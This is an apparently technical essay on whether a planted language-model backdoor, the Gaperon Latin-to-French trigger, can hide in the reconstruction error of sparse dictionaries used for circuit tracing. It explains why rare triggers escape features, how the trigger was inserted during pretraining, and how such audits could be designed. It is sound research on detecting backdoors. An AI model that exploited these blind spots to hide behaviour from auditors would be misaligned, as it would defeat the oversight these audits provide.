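# Backdoor triggers and the reconstruction error of interpretable replacement models

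## Backdoors, replacement models and what they leave out

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a language model that appears only when the input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. Circuit tracing is a way of explaining how a model arrives at its output on one prompt. It rewrites part of the model's internal computation in terms of sparse features, then graphs how these features affect one another. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often name them. The features never reproduce the computation completely, and the remainder goes into an error term. If the computation that a trigger sets off ends up in that term, a graph of the triggered output will include the backdoor's effect but not show what caused it.

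*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes a concrete case in the Gaperon models, which are English-French language models with harmless backdoors from pretraining. When an English prompt ends in the Latin words *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat*, the model continues in French. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know the phrase happens to notice the switch and draws a graph for the first French word. Working back from that word, the auditor passes one or two features that promote French output, then reaches an error node, which has no inputs. The graph shows almost no connection between the Latin words and the French output. It locates an event at a certain layer and token but doesn't explain it. This audit is hypothetical, but before pruning, every such graph has an error node at each layer and token.

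Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoored model as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the continuation, $T$ the trigger, $p^b$ the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ the target behaviour, which in the example is continuing in French. The formula describes only the model's behaviour. The same weights $\theta$ produce both branches, so the model's internals need not resemble an if-statement.

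It is also simpler than real backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that random fragments of a trigger often worked too, and in the smallest model a single token set off the behaviour roughly half the time. A test usually compares a triggered prompt with a clean one (the same prompt without the trigger) and a control (the same prompt with a harmless substitute, such as the trigger's tokens in scrambled order). Experimenters therefore have to check that the substitute doesn't also set off the behaviour.

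### Sparse features and the remainder

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, in which this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Before each of these steps, the model rescales the vector in an operation called normalisation. Attention and the MLP both add their output to the stream, so the last layer's output is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers have added. A final linear map turns that sum, at the last token,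 into one score, called a logit, for each item in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

The individual entries of such vectors are hard to interpret, since a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-expresses an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x=\hat{x}+e,\qquad \hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j h_j\,d_j .$$

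Each $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $h_j\ge 0$ is how strongly the feature fires on this token. Almost all the $h_j$ are zero, and the average number of nonzero $h_j$ is the dictionary's L0. The dictionary usually has far more features than the space it describes has dimensions. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) say in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for circuit tracing, that the ratio is often 32 to 1 or more. The vector $e$ is the reconstruction error, which makes the first equation true by definition, whatever the quality of the dictionary.

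An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not the step that produced it. A transcoder has the same parts but predicts an MLP's output from its input. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form as $f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})$ for the features and $\hat{y}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$ for the prediction. Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat{y}$ and the true output $y$. A transcoder's error is therefore a piece of the MLP's computation that the features got wrong or skipped, which should worry an auditor more than a gap in an SAE's description.

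A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the idea across layers. Hanna and colleagues trace the design to work from 2024, and in March 2025 a team at the AI company Anthropic used it for circuit tracing. The CLT of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, has features at every layer $\ell$, which take their input from the residual stream $x^\ell$ at that layer:

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell}\right).$$

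JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. A feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of all later ones, so the prediction at layer $\ell$ collects contributions from every layer up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

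$$L=\sum_{\ell}\left\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\right\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\left(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\right).$$

The reconstruction loss measures the squared distance between the predicted and true MLP outputs, so large errors count disproportionately. It does not include the model's final output.

The sparsity penalty uses the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from zero and flattens out at one. A clearly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the loss, however strongly it fires, so the penalty is roughly $\lambda$ times the number of active features. The constant $c$ sets how soon the curve flattens. The factor $\|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|$ is the length of the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. Without this factor, training could reduce the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, which leaves the reconstruction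 unchanged.

With these two terms, activating one more feature for a token lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than roughly $\lambda$. Some of the remaining error comes from a dictionary that is too small or from imperfect training, but some would remain even after perfect training because reconstructing the missing detail would raise the total loss.

### From a dictionary to a graph

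Ameisen and colleagues first use the CLT to build a replacement model, which is the original model with each MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell$, without error correction. Attention runs as usual. Features at later layers receive a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have altered. The CLT was not trained on such inputs, and errors can compound from layer to layer.

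Because of that drift, the team draws its graphs from a local replacement model instead of the replacement model itself. It builds one for each prompt, starting from a record of the original model's run on that prompt. The local model keeps attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and normalisation factors fixed at their recorded values. It also adds back the error $e^\ell=y^\ell-\hat{y}^\ell$, calculated from the same run, at every token and layer.

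The local model's output matches the original model's exactly. Both start from the same residual stream. Because the attention patterns are fixed, attention adds the same vector in both, so the features receive the same input and $\hat{y}^1$ takes its recorded value. Adding $e^1$ gives $y^1$, so the stream entering the next layer is also the same in both. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits.

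That argument holds however poor the dictionary is. A CLT with no features would give $\hat{y}^\ell=0$ and $e^\ell=y^\ell$ everywhere, and the match would still be perfect because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. Its graph would show only tokens, errors and an output, so it would explain next to nothing.

The local model also matches the original at only one point and diverges from it elsewhere, which is why Ameisen and colleagues liken it to a Taylor approximation. When they perturbed activations in both models, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar (cosine similarity about 0.8, normalised squared error about 0.4), but the discrepancies compounded in later layers. One cause is that the error stays fixed in the local model, whereas in the original a change to an MLP's input changes its output and so, in general, the error too.

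The attribution graph depicts this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate output tokens. Since attention and normalisation are fixed, the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold, and the influence of a source node $s$ on a target node $t$ is the product $A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$. Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all linear paths from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. The edges into a feature sum to the value compared with its threshold. For an error node, the error vector replaces the product of activation and decoder vectors.

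Errors act on later nodes just as features do, but they have no incoming edges because the local model treats them as constants. In the real model, the error $e^\ell$ depends on the MLP's input, so a trigger earlier in the prompt can change it. The graph includes the changed value but doesn't show that the trigger changed it.

Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". In one of their examples, the model refused a request for malware written in garbled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the garbled tokens were error nodes, so the team could not trace the origin of the later refusal features. A trigger phrase is also unusual text, so the same may well happen with a backdoor, though this is an inference from a jailbreak attempt. Hanna and colleagues warn more generally that when much of the flow through a graph starts at error nodes, the graph may fail to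 capture important mechanisms.

Holding attention fixed leaves a separate gap that is easy to misattribute to reconstruction errors. The graph includes the information that attention moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues found that attention heads in early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position. The trigger may therefore act partly through the attention patterns, and neither the features nor the errors would capture that part.

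### How much the features leave out

Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent, with an average of 88 active features per token (L0). For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, they used 30 million features and got an error of 21.7 percent with an L0 of 235. The more capable model had almost twice the normalised error, despite having three times as many features and more than twice as many active per token.

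They also ran the uncorrected replacement for the 18-layer model, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. To exclude trivial completions, the test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher. But an auditor cannot certify a replacement in place of the original when the two disagree on half of these harder prompts, which is why the error correction exists.

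Newer CLTs for open models still have sizable reconstruction errors. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which leaves about 20 to 30 percent unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model about the size of Gaperon-8B. Its best CLT left 27.07 percent of the variance unexplained with 360 active features per token. A version with JumpReLU, the activation function in Anthropic's recipe, left 32.17 percent unexplained with 452 active features per token.

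These numbers are hard to compare, so they don't show that the field has gone backwards. Zhuo and colleagues' dictionary has about 1.2 million features, a small fraction of Anthropic's. The models and training texts also differ, and the two teams may not normalise the error in the same way. In the newer work, doubling the number of features cut unexplained variance by only about 11 percent of its value. If that trend held far beyond the fitted range, halving the unexplained variance would take about 75 times as many features.

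The averages also hide large differences between layers. When every layer had the same budget of active features, the unexplained share ranged from 5–12 percent in the first few layers to over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. Letting training shift the budget towards those later layers reduced their unexplained share by less than two percentage points. On 100 ordinary prompts, even with the best CLT, about 38 percent of the path weight reaching the output began at error nodes, so a prominent error node is not evidence of a backdoor.

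### Size, information and effect

Whether a backdoor can hide from circuit tracing depends on whether the reconstruction error carries the trigger's effect to the output. The error can be large on triggered prompts, or contain information about the trigger, without carrying that effect.

The error's size is the easiest property to measure, by comparing the length of the error vector, relative to the true activation, on triggered, clean and control prompts. But an error's effect on later layers also depends on its direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a randomly oriented vector typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any given direction. An error that points along the direction that affects later layers can therefore have the same effect as a random error about 64 times longer.

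There is experimental evidence that the size of a reconstruction error does not determine its effect on a model's output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built replacement models from a model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a trained linear correction. These had substantially larger reconstruction errors than transcoders, but their output distributions stayed closer to the original model's. Further corrections lowered the reconstruction error without improving the outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what a transcoder reproduces is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

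The layer in which a reconstruction error occurs also matters. Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 63 percent of the French trigger's effect to the MLP in the last layer, and found no middle-layer MLP that made a positive contribution. If a CLT for Gaperon had the same error profile as the one for Qwen3, its largest errors would fall in layers whose MLPs seem to contribute little to the trigger's effect. This is a guess, since the two models differ, but it is reason enough not to assume that the layers with the largest errors are the ones most responsible for the backdoor.

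The information claim is that someone with only the error vectors could tell triggered prompts from controls. A trained classifier can check this. A positive result would show that the dictionary has missed something about the trigger, but not that the model uses what was missed. Antoun and colleagues met the same problem with features. One of their SAEs on attention outputs had a feature that picked out triggered prompts perfectly, but removing the selected features had no effect on the French switch. A negative result is also inconclusive, because a classifier can miss a signal that the model uses. In the middle layers of Gaperon-8B, classifiers that Kulumba and colleagues had trained to tell French from English labelled the triggered state as English, although disrupting that same position abolished the switch.

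The claim about effect is causal and needs a comparison. The trigger's effect is the change in some measure of the output between the control and the triggered prompt. This measure could be the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. The error share is the fraction of that change that passes through reconstruction errors. An error with a strong edge to a French word contributes nothing to the share if it has the same value on the control. To establish the claim, a tester has to change the errors while holding other things fixed and check whether the French output disappears.

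There is some reason to expect the answer to be yes in at least some cases. Antoun and colleagues found that, with certain SAEs trained on text without triggers, replacing the activation with its reconstruction suppressed most of the switching. The missing error may have contained something necessary for the trigger to work, or the substitution may simply have damaged the model. The imaginary auditor's graph is even weaker evidence because it comes only from a triggered prompt. Without a control for comparison, nobody can tell whether that error node has anything to do with the Latin.

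## Why a sparse dictionary can miss a rare trigger

A dictionary's training loss is an average over every token in its training text, so a feature that rarely fires has little influence on it. Let feature $i$ be active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and suppose that including it lowers the squared error on those tokens by $\Delta_i$ on average. Each activation also costs about $\lambda$ in the sparsity penalty. If features don't overlap, including this one lowers the average loss by

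$$G_i=p_i\,(\Delta_i-\lambda).$$

A dictionary with room for $N$ features does best by keeping the $N$ with the largest $G_i$.

The following example shows how low a trigger can fall in that ranking. It ignores the penalty and measures errors as fractions of the activations' variance. A trigger feature that is active on one token in a million and removes 5 percent of the variance there reduces the error by $0.000001\times 0.05=0.00000005$ of the total variance. A feature that is active on 1 percent of tokens and removes 0.1 percent of the variance there reduces it by $0.00001$, which is 200 times as much. Even if the trigger feature removed all the variance on its token, it would reduce the error by only a tenth as much as the common feature does. To match the common feature while removing 5 percent, it would have to be active on one token in 5,000.

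Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) formalize this argument in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They treat an activation as a sum of true features in orthogonal subspaces and assume that each dictionary feature responds to only one of them. The expected loss is then $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that true feature $i$ is active, $n_i$ is the number of dictionary features assigned to it, and $L_i$ is its remaining loss when active. In the simplest case, a true feature is a single direction of fixed strength. One dictionary feature cuts its loss from 1 to $\lambda$, which lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best dictionary of size $N$ represents only the $N$ most frequent features. Real features overlap, which breaks the assumptions, but the result agrees with earlier measurements cited in the paper, in which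 SAEs learned features for concepts roughly in order of frequency.

Real dictionaries seem to miss many of a model's rarer features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Chris Olah describes an SAE with 13 million features. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model could also answer questions about street intersections and knew of small coffee shops. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, he estimated that a full dictionary would need at least 100 times as many features. He called the unresolved features "dark matter". The feature for a phrase that an attacker planted in a handful of documents could easily be among them.

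A common feature can also take up more than one dictionary entry. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as the SAEs divided the circle among dozens of features. In a simulation with one very common feature of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million true ones. Researchers don't yet know whether real SAEs waste capacity like this. When the toy data varied in length as well as direction, the benefit of extra features levelled off early. If real activations vary in the same way, the problem may be mild.

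A feature's rarity matters only because the number of features and the amount of data are limited. In the formula for $G_i$, frequency multiplies both the sparsity cost and the saving, so a feature is worth having if and only if $\Delta_i$ exceeds $\lambda$. With unlimited features and data, a dictionary would include a one-in-a-million feature on the same terms as a common one.

A rare trigger provides little training data. Antoun and colleagues trained their main Gaperon SAEs on 4 billion tokens, in which a one-in-a-million trigger would supply about 4,000 tokens. Rare features are also learned more slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) derives that, for an isolated feature active with probability $\rho$, averaging over inputs multiplies the gradient of its decoder direction by $\rho$, so the same error produces a smaller correction for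 a rarer feature. The paper's own training method divides out this factor, and it improved the learning of rare features on synthetic data.

Whether a dictionary learns a rare feature also varies more between training runs. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritize consistent features, reports that training recovered frequent features more reproducibly, and that this correlation was stronger in larger dictionaries. The absence of a trigger feature from one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that a second training run would also miss it.

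### Causes other than rarity

A trigger can end up in the reconstruction error for reasons unrelated to how rare it is, and these reasons call for different remedies.

If the trigger was absent from the dictionary's training text, the loss contains no term for it, so adding more features provides no training signal to represent it. This is normal in a blind audit, where nobody knows the trigger phrase. The dictionary still reconstructs a triggered activation from features it learned on other text, and the error contains whatever those features fail to capture.

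*The dictionary is older than the backdoor.* An auditor may take a public dictionary for a base model and apply it to a version that somebody has fine-tuned. For a transcoder, the consequence follows from the definition of the error. Write $M_{\text{old}}$ and $M_{\text{new}}$ for an MLP before and after fine-tuning, and $\hat{y}(x)$ for the transcoder's prediction from the MLP's input $x$. Then

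$$e=M_{\text{new}}(x)-\hat{y}(x)=\big[M_{\text{new}}(x)-M_{\text{old}}(x)\big]+\big[M_{\text{old}}(x)-\hat{y}(x)\big].$$

The second bracket is the error the transcoder would have made on the old MLP. The first is the change fine-tuning made to the MLP's output on this input. All of that change goes into the error because $\hat{y}(x)$ depends only on $x$, though the two brackets could partly cancel, but only by chance. If fine-tuning changed the attention layers instead, the backdoor would alter $x$ itself, and the old features could at least respond to that. The Gaperon backdoors date from pretraining, so the existing experiments don't cover backdoors added by fine-tuning.

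*The signal is small, but later layers respond to it strongly.* Suppose the trigger contributes 1 percent of an activation's squared length. A feature for it can reduce the squared error by at most that amount, and if that is less than $\lambda$, even an unlimited dictionary will leave it out. But 1 percent of squared length is 10 percent of length, and a later layer that takes a linear reading of the activation responds in proportion to length. If the layer's weights line up with the signal, the trigger contributes 10 percent of the activation's length to the reading. The rest of the activation would typically contribute only 1/64 of its length, about 1.6 percent, if it pointed in a random direction relative to those weights. Real activations aren't random, so the sixfold difference only illustrates how a signal can reduce the error too little to get a feature and still determine the output.

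*The signal is not a sparse linear direction.* A sparse dictionary works well for a fixed direction that appears on few tokens, but a backdoor may not take this form. A trigger could change hundreds of common features by amounts too small to cross their thresholds, or shift a direction that is active on nearly every token. Models seem to use directions that are active this often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that SAE features which fire very often reflect something real in the model and are not just artefacts of training. The sparsity penalty applies to such a feature on almost every token, which discourages the dictionary from learning it.

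The Gaperon evidence does not settle this last possibility, that the trigger's signal has no simple form. Language classifiers, including shallow nonlinear ones, missed the signal in the middle layers, but they would also have missed a perfectly linear trigger direction that doesn't resemble French. Kulumba and colleagues leave open how separable the trigger's direction is from that of natural French.

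### What the error consists of

If the frequency argument is right, the errors of real dictionaries should contain many features too rare to be worth including. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such structure in 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They borrowed Olah's phrase "dark matter" but used it for all the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, whatever the cause. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded roughly the first 200 tokens of each, which SAEs find easier to reconstruct. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the remaining 247,000 or so activations and tested them on the rest.

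The errors were surprisingly predictable. A linear function of the original activation explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length. A linear map explained less of the variance in the whole error vector, between 15 and 72 percent depending on the SAE. Such a map can succeed when the SAE has missed features whose directions are nearly orthogonal to those it has learned, because the map only needs to project the activation onto the missing directions.

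Engels and colleagues use the map to divide the error in two. The linear error is the part that the map predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest. To interpret the split, they propose a model in which an SAE with $m$ features has learned the $m$ most common true features:

$$e=\text{Dense}(x)+\text{Introduced}(x)+\sum_{i>m}w_i\,y_i .$$

The sum contains the rarer features that the SAE lacks, with directions $y_i$ and strengths $w_i$. $\text{Dense}(x)$ stands for anything in the activation that has no sparse description, and $\text{Introduced}(x)$ for the distortion the SAE adds when reconstructing the features it has. On this account, the linear error is mostly missing features and dense structure, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced distortion. In a test on artificial activations with known amounts of noise, the method's estimates of the dense and introduced parts correlated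 with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively.

This fits the frequency argument but doesn't confirm it independently, because the model assumes from the start that SAEs learn the most common features.

Further experiments suggest that the two parts differ in kind, though the measured differences are modest. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear error, and their features were about five percentage points less interpretable by an automated test. Adding either part back to the original SAE's reconstruction during a run of the model improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so an auditor can't dismiss the nonlinear part as harmless noise.

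A missing trigger direction should be part of the linear error, but the regression might not put it there because it is fitted to ordinary text. In 247,000 activations, a one-in-a-million trigger would appear 0.25 times on average, so the map would be fitted with almost no data on it. If an auditor applied such a map to a triggered prompt and found a large nonlinear error, they could not conclude that the backdoor's signal is nonlinear.

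Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10 percent of the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the SAE reconstructions of the components feeding into it. A small part of the error that an attribution graph shows as having no source may therefore be traceable to earlier features.

### Whether scale removes the problem

A larger dictionary is not a complete remedy. Engels and colleagues found that wider SAEs had smaller errors at a given L0, but in the middle layers nearly all the improvement came from the linear part of the error. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in those layers across the widths they compared, and fell slightly in other layers. Choosing features more carefully with a slower search algorithm reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent and hardly changed the nonlinear part.

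They also compared SAEs token by token and found that multiplying a small SAE's squared errors by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's squared errors on the same tokens well. Larger dictionaries therefore mostly struggle with the same contexts as small ones. The garbled malware request, whose tokens were nearly all error nodes, may be one of these contexts. If a small dictionary reconstructs a trigger phrase poorly, a larger one trained on the same text probably will too.

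A larger dictionary is therefore not a dependable remedy. Extra width captures the rarer features late, barely reduces the nonlinear error, and doesn't help with a trigger absent from the training text. Zhuo and colleagues likewise measured slow gains from adding features to CLTs. But all these figures are averages over ordinary text, so a larger dictionary could capture one particular trigger without visibly changing any of them.

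Later work suggests that the choice of training text may matter more than dictionary width. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same split between linear and nonlinear error to SAEs for Gemma 2 9B trained only on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller and more purely nonlinear errors than general-purpose SAEs, whose errors still contained linear structure that a dictionary could in principle have learned. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) likewise specialises SAEs for rare concepts. An auditor can use this approach only with some idea of which text to specialise in.

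A wider dictionary may also help more at some layers than at others. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that researchers had fitted the joint scaling law for SAE width and sparsity at only one layer of GPT-4, and it links the differences between layers to the geometry of their activations. A scaling law fitted at one layer may therefore give an auditor the wrong forecast for the layer where a backdoor acts.

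### Why the features might cover the trigger after all

The frequency argument is based on how often the trigger appears, but a backdoor may rely mostly on components that the model uses all the time. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) prints samples of the text that planted the Gaperon triggers. In one, an English sentence about broadband providers runs up to the trigger and then continues in French, with the list of organisations intact. Text like this ties a phrase to something the model already does, and the study found that the triggers co-opt existing language components in the 1B, 8B and 24B models instead of forming circuits of their own. French is common in Gaperon's training mixture, so a dictionary is likely to include features for producing it.

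SAEs trained on data without the triggers provide a partial test. In layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, Antoun and colleagues found a feature that distinguished French-triggered prompts from controls with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 82 percent. For German, the best score was 91 percent. Amplifying a single residual-stream feature made the model continue clean English prompts in French 91 percent of the time, and amplifying another made it continue them in German 93 percent of the time. Ordinary features evidently represented both languages and responded to the triggers.

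But the reconstructions from these SAEs suppressed the triggered switching. They lost whatever normally turned up the French features, even though turning those features up directly could produce French. In layer 26, closer to the output, some trigger-free SAEs preserved most of the switching. The most likely explanation is that common features cover the end of the trigger's path better than the middle, though these runs are the best of a large search and other explanations remain possible.

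The other objection is that a trigger may be easy to learn. A fixed phrase probably produces much the same internal signal every time. If that signal is also strong, a single feature can remove a lot of error, and a modest number of examples may be enough to learn it. Antoun and colleagues found near-perfect detectors when triggers appeared in about 1 percent of the SAE's training examples, and removing selected residual features in one such SAE cut French continuations from 82 to 3 percent. So at that layer, at least, sparse linear features could represent a signal the backdoor depended on.

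This is good evidence against the idea that backdoors are inherently invisible to sparse dictionaries. We can infer much less from it about a blind audit, because auditors can't enrich the training text with a phrase they don't know. Even in the team's ordinary mixture, triggers appeared in about 0.02 percent of examples, far more often than in the one-in-a-million case. A fixed phrase planted in pretraining is also a favourable case. Kulumba and colleagues caution that context-dependent triggers, or backdoors from fine-tuning, may work through quite different circuits.

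### Predictions

The expected error share depends on which of the possible causes is responsible. The table gives the expected result of three changes to a dictionary, each made on its own. These results are inferred from the arguments above, and no experiment has yet measured the three effects together.

| Why the dictionary misses the trigger | Add triggered text to its training data | Make it wider | Lower the sparsity penalty |
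|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger too rare | Error share falls | Falls slowly | Little change |
| Trigger absent from the text | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Dictionary older than the backdoor | Falls only after retraining on the backdoored model | Little change | Little change |
| Signal too small for the penalty | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Signal not sparse or linear | Little change | Little change | Falls gradually, spread over many features |

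If rarity causes the trigger's reconstruction errors, an equally rare phrase that isn't a trigger should have errors of similar size. If the trigger's errors are much larger, something other than rarity must be involved. A tester who can train models could also plant several triggers at different frequencies. If rarity is the cause, the error share should fall as frequency rises.

If triggers reuse common mechanisms, the error share should be high in the layers that carry the signal and low near the output, where the model uses ordinary French features. If the share were low at every layer in a dictionary trained without the trigger, that would be strong evidence against the idea that backdoors are hidden in reconstruction error. A high share in a dictionary trained on plenty of text containing the trigger would rule out rarity as the explanation, leaving the signal's size or form as the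 most likely causes.

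## Choosing the model, trigger, controls and dictionaries for a test

It is best to test whether a backdoor's effect passes through reconstruction errors on a backdoor that researchers already understand. The tester has to know the trigger, because calculating the error share requires comparing triggered prompts with controls. The behaviour must also be easy to measure, because the error share is a fraction of the total effect on it. Ideally, somebody has also mapped the circuit without using a dictionary. A dictionary that misses the trigger's signal can't show which layers carry it, so without an independent map the tester can't distinguish a layer that isn't involved from one that the dictionary describes badly.

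Gaperon-8B meets all these conditions. *Gaperon* (2025), the paper that released the models, reports that the developers scattered 25,600 texts containing the French trigger through the pretraining data, and another 25,600 containing a German trigger, *Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum*. The model saw each text once during pretraining on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, so the French trigger appeared about once in every 80 to 160 million tokens. Even so, when the developers tested the French trigger on 1,000 new documents, the 8B model switched to French 98.9 percent of the time.

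Antoun and colleagues also tried the Apertus models, whose pretraining data included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, and found that the trigger didn't work reliably. Within the Gaperon family, the 8B model and the French trigger are the safest choice. Antoun and colleagues could not train SAEs reliably for the 24B model. German made up less than 1 percent of the training text, and Kulumba and colleagues' patching results for it were too noisy to interpret.

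### The mapped circuit

Kulumba and colleagues mapped the French trigger's circuit by activation patching. They ran the model on a triggered prompt and recorded its activations. They then replaced the embeddings of the trigger's tokens with random noise, which made the output revert to English. Finally, they repeated the noisy run with one component restored to its recorded value and measured how far the output moved back towards French:

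$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{noisy}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}}-LD_{\text{noisy}}}\times 100\%.$$

$LD$, the logit difference, is the average French logit minus the average English one. Most experiments used 100 prompts, with five noise samples per prompt.

The trigger consists of nine tokens, three for each Latin word. In layers 3 to 7 (counting from 0 to 31), attention heads move information from these tokens to the last position in the prompt. No single head accounted for more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25 percent.

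The signal then stays at the last position through the middle layers, and corrupting that position at any one layer stopped the switch. No MLP from layer 5 to layer 30 helped, and the language classifiers failed to detect the signal most clearly in layers 17 to 26. The MLP in layer 31 turns the signal into French logits and accounts for 63 percent of the effect. Attention in layer 17 contributed another 22 percent on average, but the figure varied widely between prompts, and switching off that layer's attention did not reduce the effect enough to confirm its role.

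Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, but their own caveats weaken this claim. They estimated the French direction from the differences in activations between 30 French sentences and their English equivalents. These differences pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger seems best hidden, there was no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. They therefore treat the patching experiments as their main evidence. It is safer to conclude only that classifiers trained on ordinary French miss the signal. A sparse dictionary might still capture it.

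*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* also maps the attention heads that the triggers share with ordinary language. In the 8B model, five of the ten most important heads for the French trigger were also among the ten most important for natural French. For German, it was six of ten. Two random sets of ten heads would rarely share even one. When the team disabled the shared heads, the 8B model's predictions of German text got worse, but its predictions of French text barely changed. The team suggests that a model trained on so much French has other ways of producing it. The evidence for the overlap is strong, but the evidence that the French trigger depends on the shared heads is weak.

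The two maps also differ on attention in the late layers. Three of the heads that stood out for both the French trigger and natural French are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no sizable contribution from attention. Differences in method could explain this. The head study inserted each head's average output over many triggered prompts, and it measured the probability of the first token of a French continuation instead of a logit difference. Even so, late attention may matter more than the first map suggests.

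### What the map predicts

The map suggests where reconstruction errors should matter, although these predictions are inferences and nobody has yet tested them with transcoders on Gaperon.

A transcoder replaces MLP outputs and leaves attention unchanged, so its errors should matter most in layer 31, where an MLP acts on the trigger's signal. If the transcoder captured nothing of what this MLP does with the signal, roughly 60 percent of the trigger's effect would pass through that layer's error. Errors in layers 5 to 30 should carry little of the effect, even if they are large.

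The earliest layers are harder to predict. Kulumba and colleagues patched MLPs only at the last position, so the map would not show an MLP that helped to assemble the Latin words at one of the other eight tokens. A tester should measure errors at all nine tokens.

Unlike a transcoder, an SAE on the residual stream replaces everything the stream contains at that point, including whatever earlier layers put there. From about layer 8 onwards, the whole signal passes through the last position, so an SAE at any of these layers will lose the backdoor if it fails to reconstruct the signal there. A residual-stream SAE at layer 15 could therefore have an error share near 100 percent while a transcoder at the same layer has a share near zero. The SAEs whose reconstructions suppressed Gaperon's switching were on the residual stream, so that result provides little evidence about transcoders.

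### Control prompts

Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". The comparison finds components that deal with the person, but not those that prepare the model to name a country, because these behave the same way in both prompts. Similarly, each control in a backdoor test rules out a different alternative explanation.

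| Control | What it shares with the triggered prompt | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | The English text | The model would have switched anyway |
| Scrambled trigger | The text and the trigger's tokens | The tokens cause the effect regardless of order |
| Harmless rare phrase | The text and an unfamiliar Latin ending | Any odd phrase would have the same effect |
| Ordinary request for French | The behaviour | The effect belongs to French output in general |

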